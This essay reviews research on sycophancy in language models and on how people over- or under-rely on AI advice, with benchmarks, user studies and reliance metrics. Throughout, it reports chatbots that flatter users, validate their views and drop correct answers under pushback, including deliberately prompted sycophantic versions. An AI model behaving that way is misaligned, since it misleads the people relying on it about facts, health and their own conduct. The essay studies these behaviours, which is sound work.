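# Measuring deference failures in the human-AI pair rather than in the model alone

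## How a person and a model can mislead each other by giving way

In AI research, sycophancy is a language model's tendency to agree with, validate or flatter a user more than the evidence warrants. A language model, the system behind a chatbot such as ChatGPT, produces text in response to text, and everything the user has already written, including opinions, shapes its response. In ordinary English, a sycophant flatters for personal gain, but researchers mostly use the term without implying a motive. In *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?*, Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) treat sycophancy as a pattern in a model's output and don't assume any intention behind it, though the experts they surveyed disagree about which behaviours count as sycophancy.

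Most tests of sycophancy involve no real users. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) asked five AI assistants factual questions, first alone and then with a remark in which the supposed user tentatively suggested a wrong answer. The remark cut accuracy by up to 27%. Those assistants are now obsolete, but researchers still commonly write the user's lines themselves and compare the model's answers with and without them.

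Training can teach a model to behave like this. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a common stage of training, people compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict which answer they will prefer, and the chatbot learns to produce answers that this second model scores highly. If people tend to prefer answers that match their own views, answers that agree with them score highly whether or not they are correct. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) sets out mathematically when such a bias in the ratings makes a model favour agreement over accuracy.

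Researchers disagree about how much training on people's approval contributes to sycophancy. Sharma and colleagues analysed 15,000 comparisons and found that matching the user's views was among the best predictors of which answer people chose. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) found only a weak preference for agreeable answers in three such datasets, and that preference was often strongest where the user was right. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) tested three open models at each stage of training. Before preference training, when the models had learned only from ordinary text and example answers, their sycophancy scores were already at least 92% of what they were afterwards. The findings may conflict partly because of how sycophancy is measured. A model can change its answer because the user's claim influences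 it strongly or because it was unsure of the answer to begin with, and *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) argues that simply counting changed answers does not separate the two. Training on approval probably adds to sycophancy in some models, but it does not look like the main source in the open ones. Outsiders can rarely run the same test on commercial chatbots, because it requires a copy of the model from every stage of training.

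A model's wrong answer does no damage until somebody uses it, so research on reliance studies what people do with the answers they get. Over-reliance is following the model when the user would have done better not to, and under-reliance is rejecting its advice when following it would have been better. Reliance is a behavior and differs from trust, since people may also rely on a system to save time or effort, as Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) point out in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*. They list sycophancy among the features of models that encourage over-reliance, because a reply that fits what the user already believes gives the user little reason to check it.

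### One question, four answers

Suppose someone with flu has been taking a combined flu medicine all day, now has a headache, and wonders whether they can also take two tablets of acetaminophen (the drug in Tylenol, called paracetamol in many countries). The FDA, the American drug regulator, counts more than 600 medicines that contain acetaminophen and warns that too much of it can cause severe liver damage. If the flu medicine is one of these and two more tablets would take the person over the daily limit, the right answer is no.

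To know what a chatbot did to this person's decision, a researcher needs four records:

- **The initial answer:** what the user believes or would choose before consulting the model. Here, that the tablets are fine.
- **The independent answer:** what the model answers when it has not been told the user's view, for instance when someone asks neutrally whether the two medicines can go together.
- **The answer after hearing the user's view:** what the model answers when the user writes that they are pretty sure it's fine to take both.
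- **The final answer:** what the user ends up believing or doing. Here, whether they swallow the tablets.

The model's independent answer has to come from a separate conversation, because once the user has typed an opinion, the model's reply may depend on it. Several separate conversations are preferable, since models often answer the same question differently on different runs. The model gave way if its answer shifts towards the user's view when the question includes that view, and the user gave way if they drop their initial answer for the model's.

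The pair is one person and one model working on the same question, and its result is the person's final answer, belief or action. A deference failure occurs when one side gives way to the other without good reason and the pair therefore ends with a worse answer than it could have reached. The flu question has at least five possible outcomes.

| What happens | Initial answer | Independent answer | After hearing the user's view | Final answer | Deference failure? |
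|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model gives way, user acts | Take them | Don't | Take them | Take them | Yes, through the model's yielding |
| Model gives way, user checks the label | Take them | Don't | Take them | Don't | No |
| Model gives way to a user who was right | Don't | Take them | Don't | Don't | No |
| Model holds firm and is wrong, user yields | Don't | Take them | Take them | Take them | Yes, through the user's yielding |
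| Model holds firm and is right, user ignores it | Take them | Don't | Don't | Take them | No, but under-reliance |

When the model gives way and the user takes the tablets, the pair loses the right answer that the model would have given to a neutral question. The user may be no worse off than if they had never asked, since they meant to take the tablets anyway. But if the user was undecided and would otherwise have read the packet, the reply left them worse off than not asking.

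*The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy* (Koyuturk, Guidotti and Ognibene, 2026) reports something close to this. Sixty people ranked items in imagined survival scenarios, discussed the ranking with OpenAI's GPT-4o, and ranked the items again. People who started with more wrong items got advice with more wrong items, and the larger the share of a person's own errors that the advice repeated, the worse the final ranking. The analysis compares the advice with expert rankings and the user's first attempt, but not with a ranking that GPT-4o produced without seeing that attempt, so the model might have made some of the shared errors anyway.

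If the user reads the label before acting, the pair gets the answer right even though the model is just as sycophantic. A test of the model alone would give the same score whether or not the user read the label.

If the user correctly points out that the label lists acetaminophen, a model that had confused the product with another one is right to change its answer. For this reason, Bhattacharjee and colleagues count only inappropriate agreement, where the situation called for correction or resistance. But a model that repeats every user's opinion will also agree with the users who are right. Researchers cannot tell from one exchange whether a model responded to a good reason or would have agreed with anything, so they have to test the same model with mistaken users as well.

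A model that holds firm on a wrong answer is not being sycophantic, but it can still cause a deference failure if a user who had the right answer gives it up. This is over-reliance, and people readily give way. In *What's the Difference?*, Röthlingshöfer, Löffler and colleagues (2026) had 81 people choose a diagnosis for short descriptions of symptoms, hear a spoken AI recommendation, and choose again. Participants changed their diagnosis in 45.7% of the trials where the AI contradicted them and 1.2% of those where it agreed. The experimenters did not score the diagnoses as right or wrong, so the result does not show how often giving way was a mistake.

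*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) scored correctness and found that, on questions where the model's confidence was low, people who saw its answers adopted its wrong answers more than half the time. But seeing the model's two leading candidate answers did not significantly change people's accuracy on the questions it got wrong, so many of them may not have had the right answer to begin with. Researchers can tell whether someone gave up a right answer only if they recorded that person's initial answer.

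A user who ignores a correct warning is under-relying on the model. That is a failure of the pair, but not a deference failure, because neither deferred to the other. It is not rare for people to resist an AI's view. *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (2025) reports that, in response to an AI's stance, people switched to its side in 21.0% of cases, showed no change in 22.1%, and moved away from its position in 19.3%. Such resistance is under-reliance only where the AI was right.

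Definitions of reliance usually start from the advice. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) defines over-reliance as accepting incorrect advice and under-reliance as rejecting correct advice. By this definition, the flu patient whose mistake the chatbot repeated and the one it talked out of a correct belief both over-relied, because both accepted incorrect advice. Only the initial and independent answers show that the error began with the person in the first conversation and with the model in the second.

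Another pattern looks like sycophancy to the user. In *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right*, Rosbach, Kießig and colleagues (2024) asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the share of tumour cells in tissue images, first alone and then, after a two-week break, with an AI system's estimate in view. When the system's estimate was close to an expert's own mistaken one, the expert tended to follow it more closely, which Rosbach and colleagues call false confirmation. If the system reached its estimate independently of the expert's, this is not a deference failure, because neither side gave way and neither started with the right answer, but the expert was still left with a mistake that a second source seemed to support.

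### Why an echo passes for a second opinion

Agreement is normally good evidence, but not when it was certain in advance. Suppose the flu patient is 60% sure that the tablets are safe and consults an adviser who is right four times out of five, whatever the patient thinks. If this adviser agrees, the patient should become about 86% sure. If the adviser is instead someone who agrees with everybody, the agreement carries no information and the patient should stay at 60%. A patient who mistakes the second adviser for the first will reason correctly from that mistake and become about 86% sure without having learned anything about the tablets.

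*A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) analyzes how an agreeable chatbot can mislead a user who asks for evidence and not just a verdict. Someone who sees the numbers 2, 4, 6 and guesses the rule "increases by 2" may get 8, 10, 12 from the chatbot. These numbers fit the guess because they were generated from it. A user who assumes they were chosen independently of the guess will grow steadily more certain without getting any closer to the real rule, which might be any three even numbers. This can happen without vanity or wishful thinking, as long as the user is mistaken about where the examples came from.

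An experiment from before chatbots suggests that agreement makes people more confident even when they know it was selected to match their own view. In *Spurious Consensus and Opinion Revision*, Yaniv, Choshen-Hillel and Milyavsky (2009) had people estimate the calories in various foods, see other people's estimates, and revise their own. Overcoming Bias' *Echo Chamber Confidence* quotes the details. A notice told participants on half the trials that the three estimates they saw were a random draw from a pool of 100, and on the other half that they were the estimates closest to their own. Confidence rose only on the trials with the closest estimates, even though the notice gave participants reason to discount that agreement. They bet on their accuracy in 58% of those trials and 42% of the others.

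People reacted similarly to AI advice in the self-diagnosis experiment. Röthlingshöfer and colleagues fixed in advance whether the AI would agree with participants, so its agreement gave no information about which diagnosis was better. Participants' confidence still rose by almost one point on a seven-point scale when the AI agreed, and fell by less than a tenth of a point when it disagreed.

A user can avoid the echo by asking before giving an opinion, but this is hard to teach. Koyuturk and colleagues trained 32 of their 60 participants in habits of this kind, including leaving their own assumptions out of the prompt. Compared with a group that got general prompting advice, GPT-4o was then less likely to put a wrong item at the exact rank the user had given it. However, the share of users' errors that appeared in GPT-4o's advice did not measurably fall.

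There is a serious argument that a sycophantic model need not mislead its user. Few chatbots agree with everybody, and many users know that chatbots flatter. If a model agrees with nine in ten users who are right and half of those who are wrong, its agreement should move the flu patient from 60% to 73%, and a patient who makes that allowance has not been misled. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) argues that people do something like this on average, and that "conversational sycophancy and behavioral distortions need not coincide." The study recorded which way 1,500 people were leaning on a range of economic and social choices, let some of them talk to a chatbot, and recorded their final decisions. The baseline model, which was not instructed to be more agreeable, was still 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument if it supported the user's leaning. Even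 so, people who had leaned in opposite directions ended up closer together after talking to it than people who had no chatbot.

### A property of the answers or of the pair?

So it is unclear what a test of sycophancy should measure. One option is to treat sycophancy as a property of the model's answers, which developers can change directly and test on thousands of invented users without recruiting anyone. Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025) object in *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models* that the idea makes no sense without a human to please, and that the studies they reviewed never measured how people perceive the behaviour. They would prefer a more modest label, such as "agreeableness bias", for tests on outputs alone.

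However, how people perceive flattery does not determine what they do. Someone may see through it and take the tablets anyway, or enjoy it and still check the label. Treating sycophancy as a property of the pair's results would measure it where the harm occurs, but a model could then look harmless because its users were careful, and its score would change with each new group of people. A third option is to measure both, using "sycophancy" for the model's answers and "deference failure" for what happens to the pair. Measuring both requires recruiting people and recording all four answers, which is slow and expensive. Whether this is worthwhile depends largely on how well testing the model alone already predicts what people go on to do.

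## Whether tests of the model alone predict results with people

Only a few studies have tested the same models alone and with people, and in those, results from the model alone predicted results with people poorly. This evidence against testing models alone is limited because one large study mostly measured something other than sycophancy, and another, which did vary sycophancy, was too small to rule out effects that would matter.

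### What the tests do

Most tests of sycophancy compare a model's answers with and without a scripted user's remarks, and they differ mainly in what that user does.

In many tests, the model answers a factual question, the user objects, and the researchers count how often the model gives up a correct answer. The objection can be slight. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (Gupta, Jindal and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which asking "are you sure?" flipped 46% of answers, averaged across ten models and seven tasks. SycEval, a benchmark (a fixed set of questions with a rule for scoring the answers), strengthens the objection in four steps: a bare objection, a claim of expertise, an invented justification, and a fake citation. It also separately counts the cases where an objection moves a model from a wrong answer to the right one. This second count matters because a model that never changed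 its answer would be a poor adviser despite a perfect score on the first.

In other tests, the user states an opinion and then asks a question with two possible answers, one of which matches that opinion. A model that ignored the opinion would match it about half the time. Naveed and Fain (2026) ran three such tests on OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, covering philosophy, politics and research on language technology. With no special instructions, the model matched the user's opinion between 71.7% and 79.9% of the time.

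Researchers test whether a model reviews work more favorably when the user claims to have written it. They show the model the same poem, argument or piece of mathematics with and without that claim, and a second model judges which review is more positive. If the claim made no difference, each review would be judged more positive half the time. Excluding ties, GPT-5.4-mini's review was more positive with the claim in 79.5% of cases. When the user said they really liked the work, the figure was 94.7%.

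ELEPHANT, another benchmark, covers personal advice, where there is often no right answer for the model to abandon. A second model marks whether each reply validates the user's feelings, avoids direct guidance, or accepts the user's account without question. Some of this is ordinary politeness, so researchers can mark human-written advice the same way and compare, as Yang and colleagues did. ELEPHANT also includes conflicts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong, each paired with a retelling from the other side. GPT-5.4-mini cleared both parties in 24.6% of 1,591 pairs of accounts.

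The scores depend heavily on how researchers word the user's lines. SycEval reported that models give way more often when the user objects before they have answered than when the user objects afterwards. Gupta and colleagues noticed that, at the two weakest strengths of objection, the early version named an answer ("I think the answer is B") and the late one didn't. When they named an answer in the late version too, models adopted the user's answer 14 to 50 percentage points more often. Late objections then swayed models more than early ones in three of five comparisons.

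Even moving the instruction about how to format the reply from the objection to the original question made one small model give way 19 points more often and another 8 points less often, on the same 36 questions. Gupta and colleagues tested only three small open models, so the size of these effects may not carry over to commercial chatbots. But the mismatch is in SycEval's wording, so it affects every model that researchers score with it.

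### When the user's opinion is evidence

When researchers don't know the right answer, these methods count any shift towards the user's view as a fault. They therefore cannot distinguish flattery from a reasonable response to someone who may know more than the model, such as a flu patient who has just read the label on their medicine.

Atwell, Heydari and colleagues (2025), in *BASIL*, try to separate sycophancy from a reasonable response to an opinion by adding a third condition. They ask a model for the probability of an outcome, such as a negotiation ending in a deal. The first version of the question includes no opinion. In the second, someone with a randomly chosen first name believes there will be a deal. In the third, the user believes it. If the model treated opinions purely as evidence, whose opinion it was should matter little. BASIL therefore takes the effect of the other person's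 opinion as the reasonable response, and counts only the additional effect of the user's opinion as sycophancy.

The extra movement was small for GPT-4o-mini. BASIL measures changes in log odds (the logarithm of the probability for an outcome divided by the probability against it), and the change was 0.32 when someone else held the opinion and 0.40 when the user did. If the model had started at 50%, someone else's opinion would have moved it to about 58% and the user's to about 60%. So about four-fifths of the movement that would count as sycophancy in a simple comparison also occurred when the opinion was another person's. Someone else's opinion made almost no difference to Meta's tiny Llama 3.2 1B, while the user's would have moved it from 50% to about 76%. The extra movement for the user's opinion was statistically significant in all six models that Atwell and colleagues report.

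The third condition is an imperfect control. Atwell and colleagues point out that mentioning only one person's opinion may hint that the user shares it, in which case BASIL subtracts some sycophancy along with the effect of the evidence. BASIL can also count justified deference as sycophancy. The flu patient has the packet in hand and a stranger does not, so it may be right to give the patient's view more weight.

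BASIL's other measure is whether the model's own probabilities fit together. Suppose a model gives a deal a 40% chance, and considers a friendly opening offer 60% likely if there will be a deal and 30% likely if there won't. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, then fixes what the model should answer once it learns that the opening offer was friendly:

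(0.6 × 0.4) ÷ (0.6 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.6) ≈ 0.57

Suppose a model's own figures imply a 57% chance of a deal. If it answers 57% without hearing an opinion and 75% after the user predicts a deal, deferring to the user has made it less consistent with those figures. But if it answers 45% at first and 57% after hearing the user, deferring has made it more consistent. Atwell and colleagues found both effects. Sycophancy usually increased the error when the model had already reacted too strongly to the evidence, and nearly always reduced it when the model had reacted too weakly. They regard the improvement as accidental rather than as better reasoning.

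Neither measure needs a right answer, so researchers can use BASIL on moral questions and other matters of judgement. SycoDrift, a test by Bhattacharjee and colleagues, is more direct. It labels each of the user's claims for how valid it is, how much is at stake and how open the question is, and the grader uses the labels to decide whether agreement was appropriate. The grader's decision is easier to interpret than a change in log odds, but somebody has to judge the claims first.

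Separating sycophancy from responses to evidence also doesn't show which influence is harmful. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) cites an evaluation of ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's health product, in which some questions mentioned that family or friends had played down the patient's symptoms. In borderline cases, these mentions multiplied the odds of a changed recommendation by almost 12, and most changes were towards less urgent care. BASIL would classify that as a response to someone else's opinion, not sycophancy, but a patient who stayed at home because of it would be no safer than if the model had been sycophantic.

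### One word for several behaviours

Prediction is also difficult because tests of sycophancy don't all test the same thing. Ye and colleagues reviewed 70 papers published between 2023 and 2026 and sorted them by the behaviours they described. Forty-four covered models that openly side with a user's factual or logical error, 30 covered models that openly adopt a user's opinion, and 12 covered open praise of the user's abilities or character. Fewer papers covered subtler behaviour. Sixteen looked at models that favour a user's opinion by leaving out the other side, and one looked at models that quietly lower their standards for a user.

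A model can do well on one of these tests and badly on another. SycEval, which tests whether models abandon facts under pressure, ranked Google's Gemini as the most sycophantic model it tested, while ELEPHANT ranked Gemini as the least. OpenAI reported making changes to reduce sycophancy in GPT-5, but the model still scored as substantially sycophantic on ELEPHANT. These results could all be correct, because training a model to stand by its facts may do nothing to stop it from telling people that they behaved well in an argument with their sister.

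The 106 experts surveyed by Ye and colleagues were no more consistent. Almost all of them (94.3%) agreed that sycophancy is a significant problem in current systems. Their average ranking of 24 behaviours was very stable, with abandoning a correct answer under pushback at the top. But individual experts' ratings had little in common, with a single expert's ratings having a reliability of 0.18, where 1 is perfect agreement. The largest grey area was behaviour that flatters the person indirectly, through a deferential tone or by holding back criticism.

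Model-only tests may therefore predict some results with people and not others. A test of whether a model sticks to the facts when a user pushes back might predict whether people get facts right, but not whether they make up with their sister. Ye and colleagues cite an experiment that suggests this, in which validating language mainly made people enjoy the conversation more, while one-sided facts mainly made their attitudes more extreme.

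### The same models, with and without people

The best-known comparison comes from medicine. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, *Nature Medicine*, 2026), 1,298 people in Britain imagined themselves in everyday medical situations, such as having a sudden terrible headache on a night out. They chose what to do, on a five-point scale from staying at home to calling an ambulance, and named the conditions they thought might explain the symptoms. Some could consult GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+. The comparison group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly a search engine or a trusted site such as the National Health Service's.

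When the researchers gave the models the full written scenario, the models named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People who consulted the same models did so in fewer than 34.5% of cases. The comparison arm, which worked without the models, did better than those people, with 1.76 times the odds of naming a relevant condition. The models alone chose the right course of action 56.3% of the time. People using them did so less than 44.2% of the time, which was no better or worse than the comparison arm.

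Bean and colleagues also searched the conversations, which makes it possible to see where the right answer went missing.

| Share of cases with a relevant condition | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model given the full scenario | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model talking to a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Participant's final answer | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% |

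The first problem was that participants often left out relevant information. In a sample of 30 conversations, 16 participants began with only part of it, and only seven of them supplied more later. Small omissions could have serious effects. Two people described a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light, which are signs of bleeding around the brain. Only one mentioned that the headache had come on suddenly. That person was advised to seek emergency care, while the other was advised to lie down in a dark room.

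Information was lost a second time between the model's replies and the participant's answer. The model mentioned a relevant condition in about two-thirds of conversations, but participants left at least half of those mentions out of their answers. Part of the reason is that the models offered an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and only 34.0% of these were correct. Participants were barely able to pick out the correct ones, and only 38.7% of the conditions they finally listed were correct.

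Two tests without real users didn't reveal the problem. The three models mostly passed 236 medical exam questions on the same conditions, but their scores were largely unrelated to how well people did when using them. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on the exam questions for a scenario while fewer than 20% of its users got that scenario right. Bean and colleagues then replaced the participants with a model playing the patient. These simulated patients named a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases, far more often than real people did, and they did poorly on different scenarios. Their results also varied too little. Ten simulated patients given the same scenario and the same model usually either all chose the right course of action or all chose a wrong one.

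However, this gap is mostly a failure of communication rather than deference. The models lacked information, and participants couldn't tell good suggestions from bad ones, so the study is good evidence that a model's knowledge doesn't automatically reach its users. Sycophancy may have contributed, since several people asked leading questions such as "Could this be related to stress?", which narrowed the model's answers. But participants gave no initial answer before consulting a model, so the study cannot show how often either side talked the other out of something correct. This makes it weak evidence about whether tests of sycophancy predict harm.

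The models are also old. Participants used them between August and October 2024, and there does not seem to be a direct replication with current ones. The closest study is Google's *SymptomAI* (Breda, Yousif and colleagues, 2026), which used a slightly newer model, Gemini 2.0 Flash. It randomly assigned 13,917 users of the Fitbit app to one of five symptom checkers built on that model. One let the user lead the conversation, as most chatbots do, and the other four asked follow-up questions to draw out more information. The four that asked questions were on average 27.6% more accurate, judged against diagnoses that participants had received from clinicians.

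This supports the idea that much of the first loss came from models not asking questions. It isn't evidence about the second loss, because Breda and colleagues scored the model's list of likely conditions, not what the user understood from it. A model that asks better questions could still leave users unable to choose from its list.

More recent models do well on medical cases when tested alone, but their scores depend on the test format. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) tested six leading models on 60 cases in several formats. Overall accuracy stayed between 78.7% and 84.4%, but on the four clearest emergencies, the share of replies that underestimated the urgency ranged from 16.7% to 50.0%. A model-only test can therefore give a stable average but be unreliable on the cases where a mistake would do the most harm.

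Tests of the model alone predict results with people better when they resemble ordinary use. *ChatBench* (Chang, Anderson and Hofman, 2025) put 396 multiple-choice questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning both to models alone and to people who could chat with those models. When the models had to reply with a single letter, as in many standard tests, their accuracy differed from that of the human-AI pairs by 21 percentage points on average. When the models could reply freely, the difference fell to 10 points.

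Even then, the model's score on a particular question only weakly predicted the pair's score. The correlation was about 0.45, but Chang and colleagues calculate that it would have been at least 0.88 if pairs performed just like models on their own. The test also overstated the difference between models. GPT-4o beat the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B by 25 points alone, but by only 5 to 9 with people. People sometimes left out information when they passed a question on, which reduced the stronger model's advantage, and they caught some of the weaker model's mistakes.

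A test of the model alone can also underestimate how well people will do with the model. *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (2026) reports that people improved by 16 to 24 percentage points when they worked with an AI, and that they gained even on questions the AI could not solve alone. In a second dataset, where the AI gave advice without conversation, people gained nothing on the questions it got wrong. Being able to argue with a model may help people correct its wrong answers.

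### Four versions of one chatbot

Naveed and Fain varied how sycophantic the model was, which none of those studies did. They used system prompts, the instructions a chatbot receives before a conversation starts, to make three versions of GPT-5.4-mini, and kept the baseline model for comparison. They instructed the "objective" version to put accuracy first and to hold its position unless the user gave it a reason to change. The "soft-sycophantic" version had to affirm the user first and raise concerns only gently. The "hard-sycophantic" version could never tell users they were wrong and had to back down whenever they pushed.

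In one experiment, 200 people discussed three policy questions, such as whether a four-day working week should be standard, with one of the four versions. In the other, 198 people drafted two emails, got feedback from one of the versions, and revised their drafts.

| | Objective | Baseline | Soft | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Model alone** | | | | |
| Accuracy on neutral questions | 53.0% | 54.3% | 53.6% | 53.6% |
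| Accuracy after repeated challenges | 81.9% | 59.6% | 44.7% | 8.7% |
| Cleared both sides of a conflict | 19.4% | 24.6% | 40.7% | 62.7% |
| **With people** | | | | |
| Discussions where the person's opinion changed | 36.1% | 37.7% | 35.7% | 38.9% |
| Average gain in writing score (scale of 0 to 5) | 0.34 | 0.29 | 0.32 | 0.24 |

The two accuracy rows use different questions, so figures can be compared within each row but not between the two. In the top half of the table, the hard-sycophantic version abandoned almost all its correct answers under pressure. In the bottom half, the versions did not differ detectably in how often opinions changed or in the quality of the final emails.

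But the experiments could easily have missed real differences. If the four groups were about equal in size, each had around 50 people and 150 discussions. By a rough calculation that treats every discussion as independent, a study of this size could reliably detect a difference between two versions only if one changed opinions about 15 percentage points more often than the other. The true threshold is somewhat higher because each person had three discussions. The writing result is more informative, because the data rule out a difference of more than about 0.2 points in final quality between any version and the baseline model. But the average improvement from all the feedback was only 0.3 points, so one version could have been half as useful as another without the experiment detecting it.

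The measure of opinion change also counts any movement, so a version that made people more extreme and one that made them more moderate could score the same. There are signs that something like this happened. Compared with the baseline model, the objective version moved people 0.36 points towards disagreeing with the statement under discussion, on a five-point scale. People also became less confident in 13.9% of discussions with it, compared with 3.6% with the baseline model, although that result was no longer clearly significant after a correction for the number of outcomes tested. The model's behaviour therefore probably affected what people thought, but not how often they changed their minds.

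The choice of tasks matters at least as much as the numbers. The most dramatic benchmark result came from a test in which a user repeatedly insists on a wrong answer. Participants had little occasion to do that, because the policy questions had no right answer, people asking for comments on an email rarely have a factual claim to defend, and discussions averaged only 3.4 exchanges. The four versions are equally accurate when users don't apply pressure, as the row for neutral questions shows. The emails were also fairly easy, and 64.1% of the writers rated their own English as advanced. A fairer test of the benchmark would have had people answer the same kind of factual questions with each version.

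The benchmarks did predict people's lower ratings of the objective version, which scored below all the others for respect and satisfaction and below the baseline model for trust. Its average for respect was 3.66 out of 5, compared with 4.47 for the hard-sycophantic version. But the ratings didn't distinguish the baseline model from either sycophantic version, even though the three scored very differently on the benchmarks. The instructions also changed the tone along with the amount of agreement, since the objective version was also instructed to skip unnecessary praise. Naveed and Fain acknowledge that people may have disliked its tone rather than its independence.

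This leaves the question more open than the table suggests. A large gap on a benchmark does not guarantee a large difference in what people do, but prediction may be possible with other tasks and a closer match between test and outcome. In experiments on people's choices, the sycophancy of a model's first reply tracked its effect on what they chose.

### The case for testing the model alone

Model-only tests have practical advantages that don't depend on how well they predict results with people. The first is speed. Bean and colleagues finished collecting data in October 2024 and published in February 2026, by which time people had moved on to other models. A developer can run a benchmark overnight on every version it is considering. Yang and colleagues ran three benchmarks on models at each stage of training, including stages the public would never use. Recruiting new participants for every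 stage would have been impractical. Money is less of an obstacle, as Naveed and Fain offered each participant $6.67, or about $2,650 in total.

Tests with invented users also hold the user constant. If two models get exactly the same words, a difference between their answers comes from the models or from chance, and researchers can account for chance by repeating the question. Gupta and colleagues ran each question 20 times, because a model that gives way on one run in five can look firm if researchers record only its most likely answer. Real people cannot have the same conversation 20 times. When a human-AI pair makes an error, it is also harder to tell whether the person or the model was at fault, and working that out requires separate formal methods.

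Some situations are too dangerous to test on people. Naveed and Fain kept to harmless topics so that the sycophantic versions would not influence anyone's views on something important, and Bean and colleagues used imaginary patients. Researchers can tell a model a thousand times that a double dose of acetaminophen is fine and count how often it agrees, but they can't ethically test how many people would take the tablets.

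Developers also control the model but not its users. A company can't make its customers read labels or describe their symptoms fully, but it can train its model to mention the daily limit. To do that, it needs to know whether the model leaves the limit out, even when a careful user would catch the omission. But the Google study suggests that developers can get better information from users by having the model ask for it, and a test that gives the model all the facts gives developers no reason to try this.

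Finally, telling people what they want to hear may be wrong even if it does no damage. Someone who asks whether they treated a friend badly usually wants an honest answer. A model that says they did nothing wrong, but would have sided with the friend if the friend had asked, hasn't given one. Ye and colleagues note that Anthropic's published principles for its models treat sycophancy largely as a flaw of character, while OpenAI's treat it as a failure to provide accurate information. On either view, the fault is in the model's answer, so testing the model alone is enough to find it.

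People who worry about sycophancy mostly worry about its effects, and lawmakers are starting to define it by those effects. A California bill, SB 1119, counts a chatbot as excessively sycophantic if its behaviour is likely to "subvert or impair the user's autonomy, decision making, or choice". A benchmark score can't settle whether a chatbot meets that definition, because the definition depends on what happens to the user.

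## How to score the pair

A score for the pair has to start from people's final answers. The simplest score is accuracy, the share of questions that people get right when they work with the model. Raees and Papangelis found it in 16 of the 22 studies they reviewed. Accuracy measures how well the pair did, but not whether the person followed the model too often, too rarely or on the wrong occasions. Researchers have developed other measures for that, mostly with software that gives every user the same recommendation. These measures can fail when the recommendation depends on what the user has said.

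To compare the measures, suppose a user and a model answer the same 100 questions, each with two options. Working alone, the user gets 60 right and the model gets 80 right. Their errors are independent, so the model is equally likely to be wrong whether the user is right or wrong.

| | Model right | Model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **User right** | 48 | 12 |
| **User wrong** | 32 | 8 |

The user answers each question, sees the model's answer, and then gives a final answer. The user's first answer matches the model's on 56 questions, and the user keeps it. On the other 44, the user follows the model 75% of the time when it is right and resists it 75% of the time when it is wrong. The pair therefore gets 48 questions right where both were right at first, 24 where the user follows good advice, and 9 where the user resists bad advice. The total is 81, one more than the model gets alone.

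### Measures of how people use advice

For questions with a fixed set of answers, He, Kuiper and Gadiraju (2023), in *Knowing About Knowing*, give formulas for several standard measures.

| Measure | Formula | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement fraction | final answers that match the model's ÷ all final answers | 83 ÷ 100 = 83% |
| Switch fraction | switches to the model's answer ÷ initial disagreements | 27 ÷ 44 = 61% |
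| Relative AI reliance (RAIR) | switches to a right answer from the model ÷ cases where the user was wrong and the model right | 24 ÷ 32 = 75% |
| Relative self-reliance (RSR) | right initial answers that the user kept ÷ cases where the user was right and the model wrong | 9 ÷ 12 = 75% |

The agreement fraction is the crudest of these measures. In 56 of the 83 matches, the user had already chosen the same answer and may not have relied on the model. The switch fraction avoids this problem by counting only cases where the user's first answer differed from the model's, but it treats a switch to a wrong answer like a switch to a right one. Schemmer and colleagues proposed RAIR and RSR in 2023 to separate the two, and about half of the studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed use them.

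RAIR and RSR need to be reported together, because a user can get a perfect score on either one without any judgement. Someone who accepts all advice has a RAIR of 1 and an RSR of 0, and someone who ignores all advice has the reverse. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) found a trade-off between the two. When the AI's explanations included examples, RAIR was between 0.3% and 32.9% higher than with explanations that only pointed to features of the case, but RSR was between 1.0% and 24.6% lower than with no explanation. The ranges are wide, but the examples seem to have made people more willing to accept advice, good or bad.

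For numerical answers, researchers use the weight of advice, which is how far the user moves towards the advice as a share of the distance between them:

Weight of advice = (final answer − initial answer) ÷ (advice − initial answer)

If a user guesses that a muffin has 200 calories, hears 300 from the model and settles on 250, the weight of advice is 50 ÷ 100 = 0.5. A weight of 0 means the user ignored the advice, and a weight of 1 means they adopted it completely. If the advice equals the initial answer, the weight is undefined because the formula divides by zero.

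### The best the pair could have done

These measures describe what people did, but not how much it hurt their performance. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) also argue in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* that judging each decision by whether the AI turned out to be right can lead to contradictory conclusions. In many experiments, pairs do better than people alone but worse than the AI alone, which suggests people should have followed the AI more. Yet most of the pairs' mistakes come from accepting wrong advice, which suggests people should have followed it less. Both findings can be true if people follow the AI about as often as they should, but on the wrong questions.

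Judging by hindsight also treats all mistakes as equally bad. Following a model that turns out to be wrong is a small error if the user's own answer was no more likely to be right, and a large one if the user had good reason to be confident in their own answer. Guo and colleagues therefore measure each error by how much it lowers the user's expected score.

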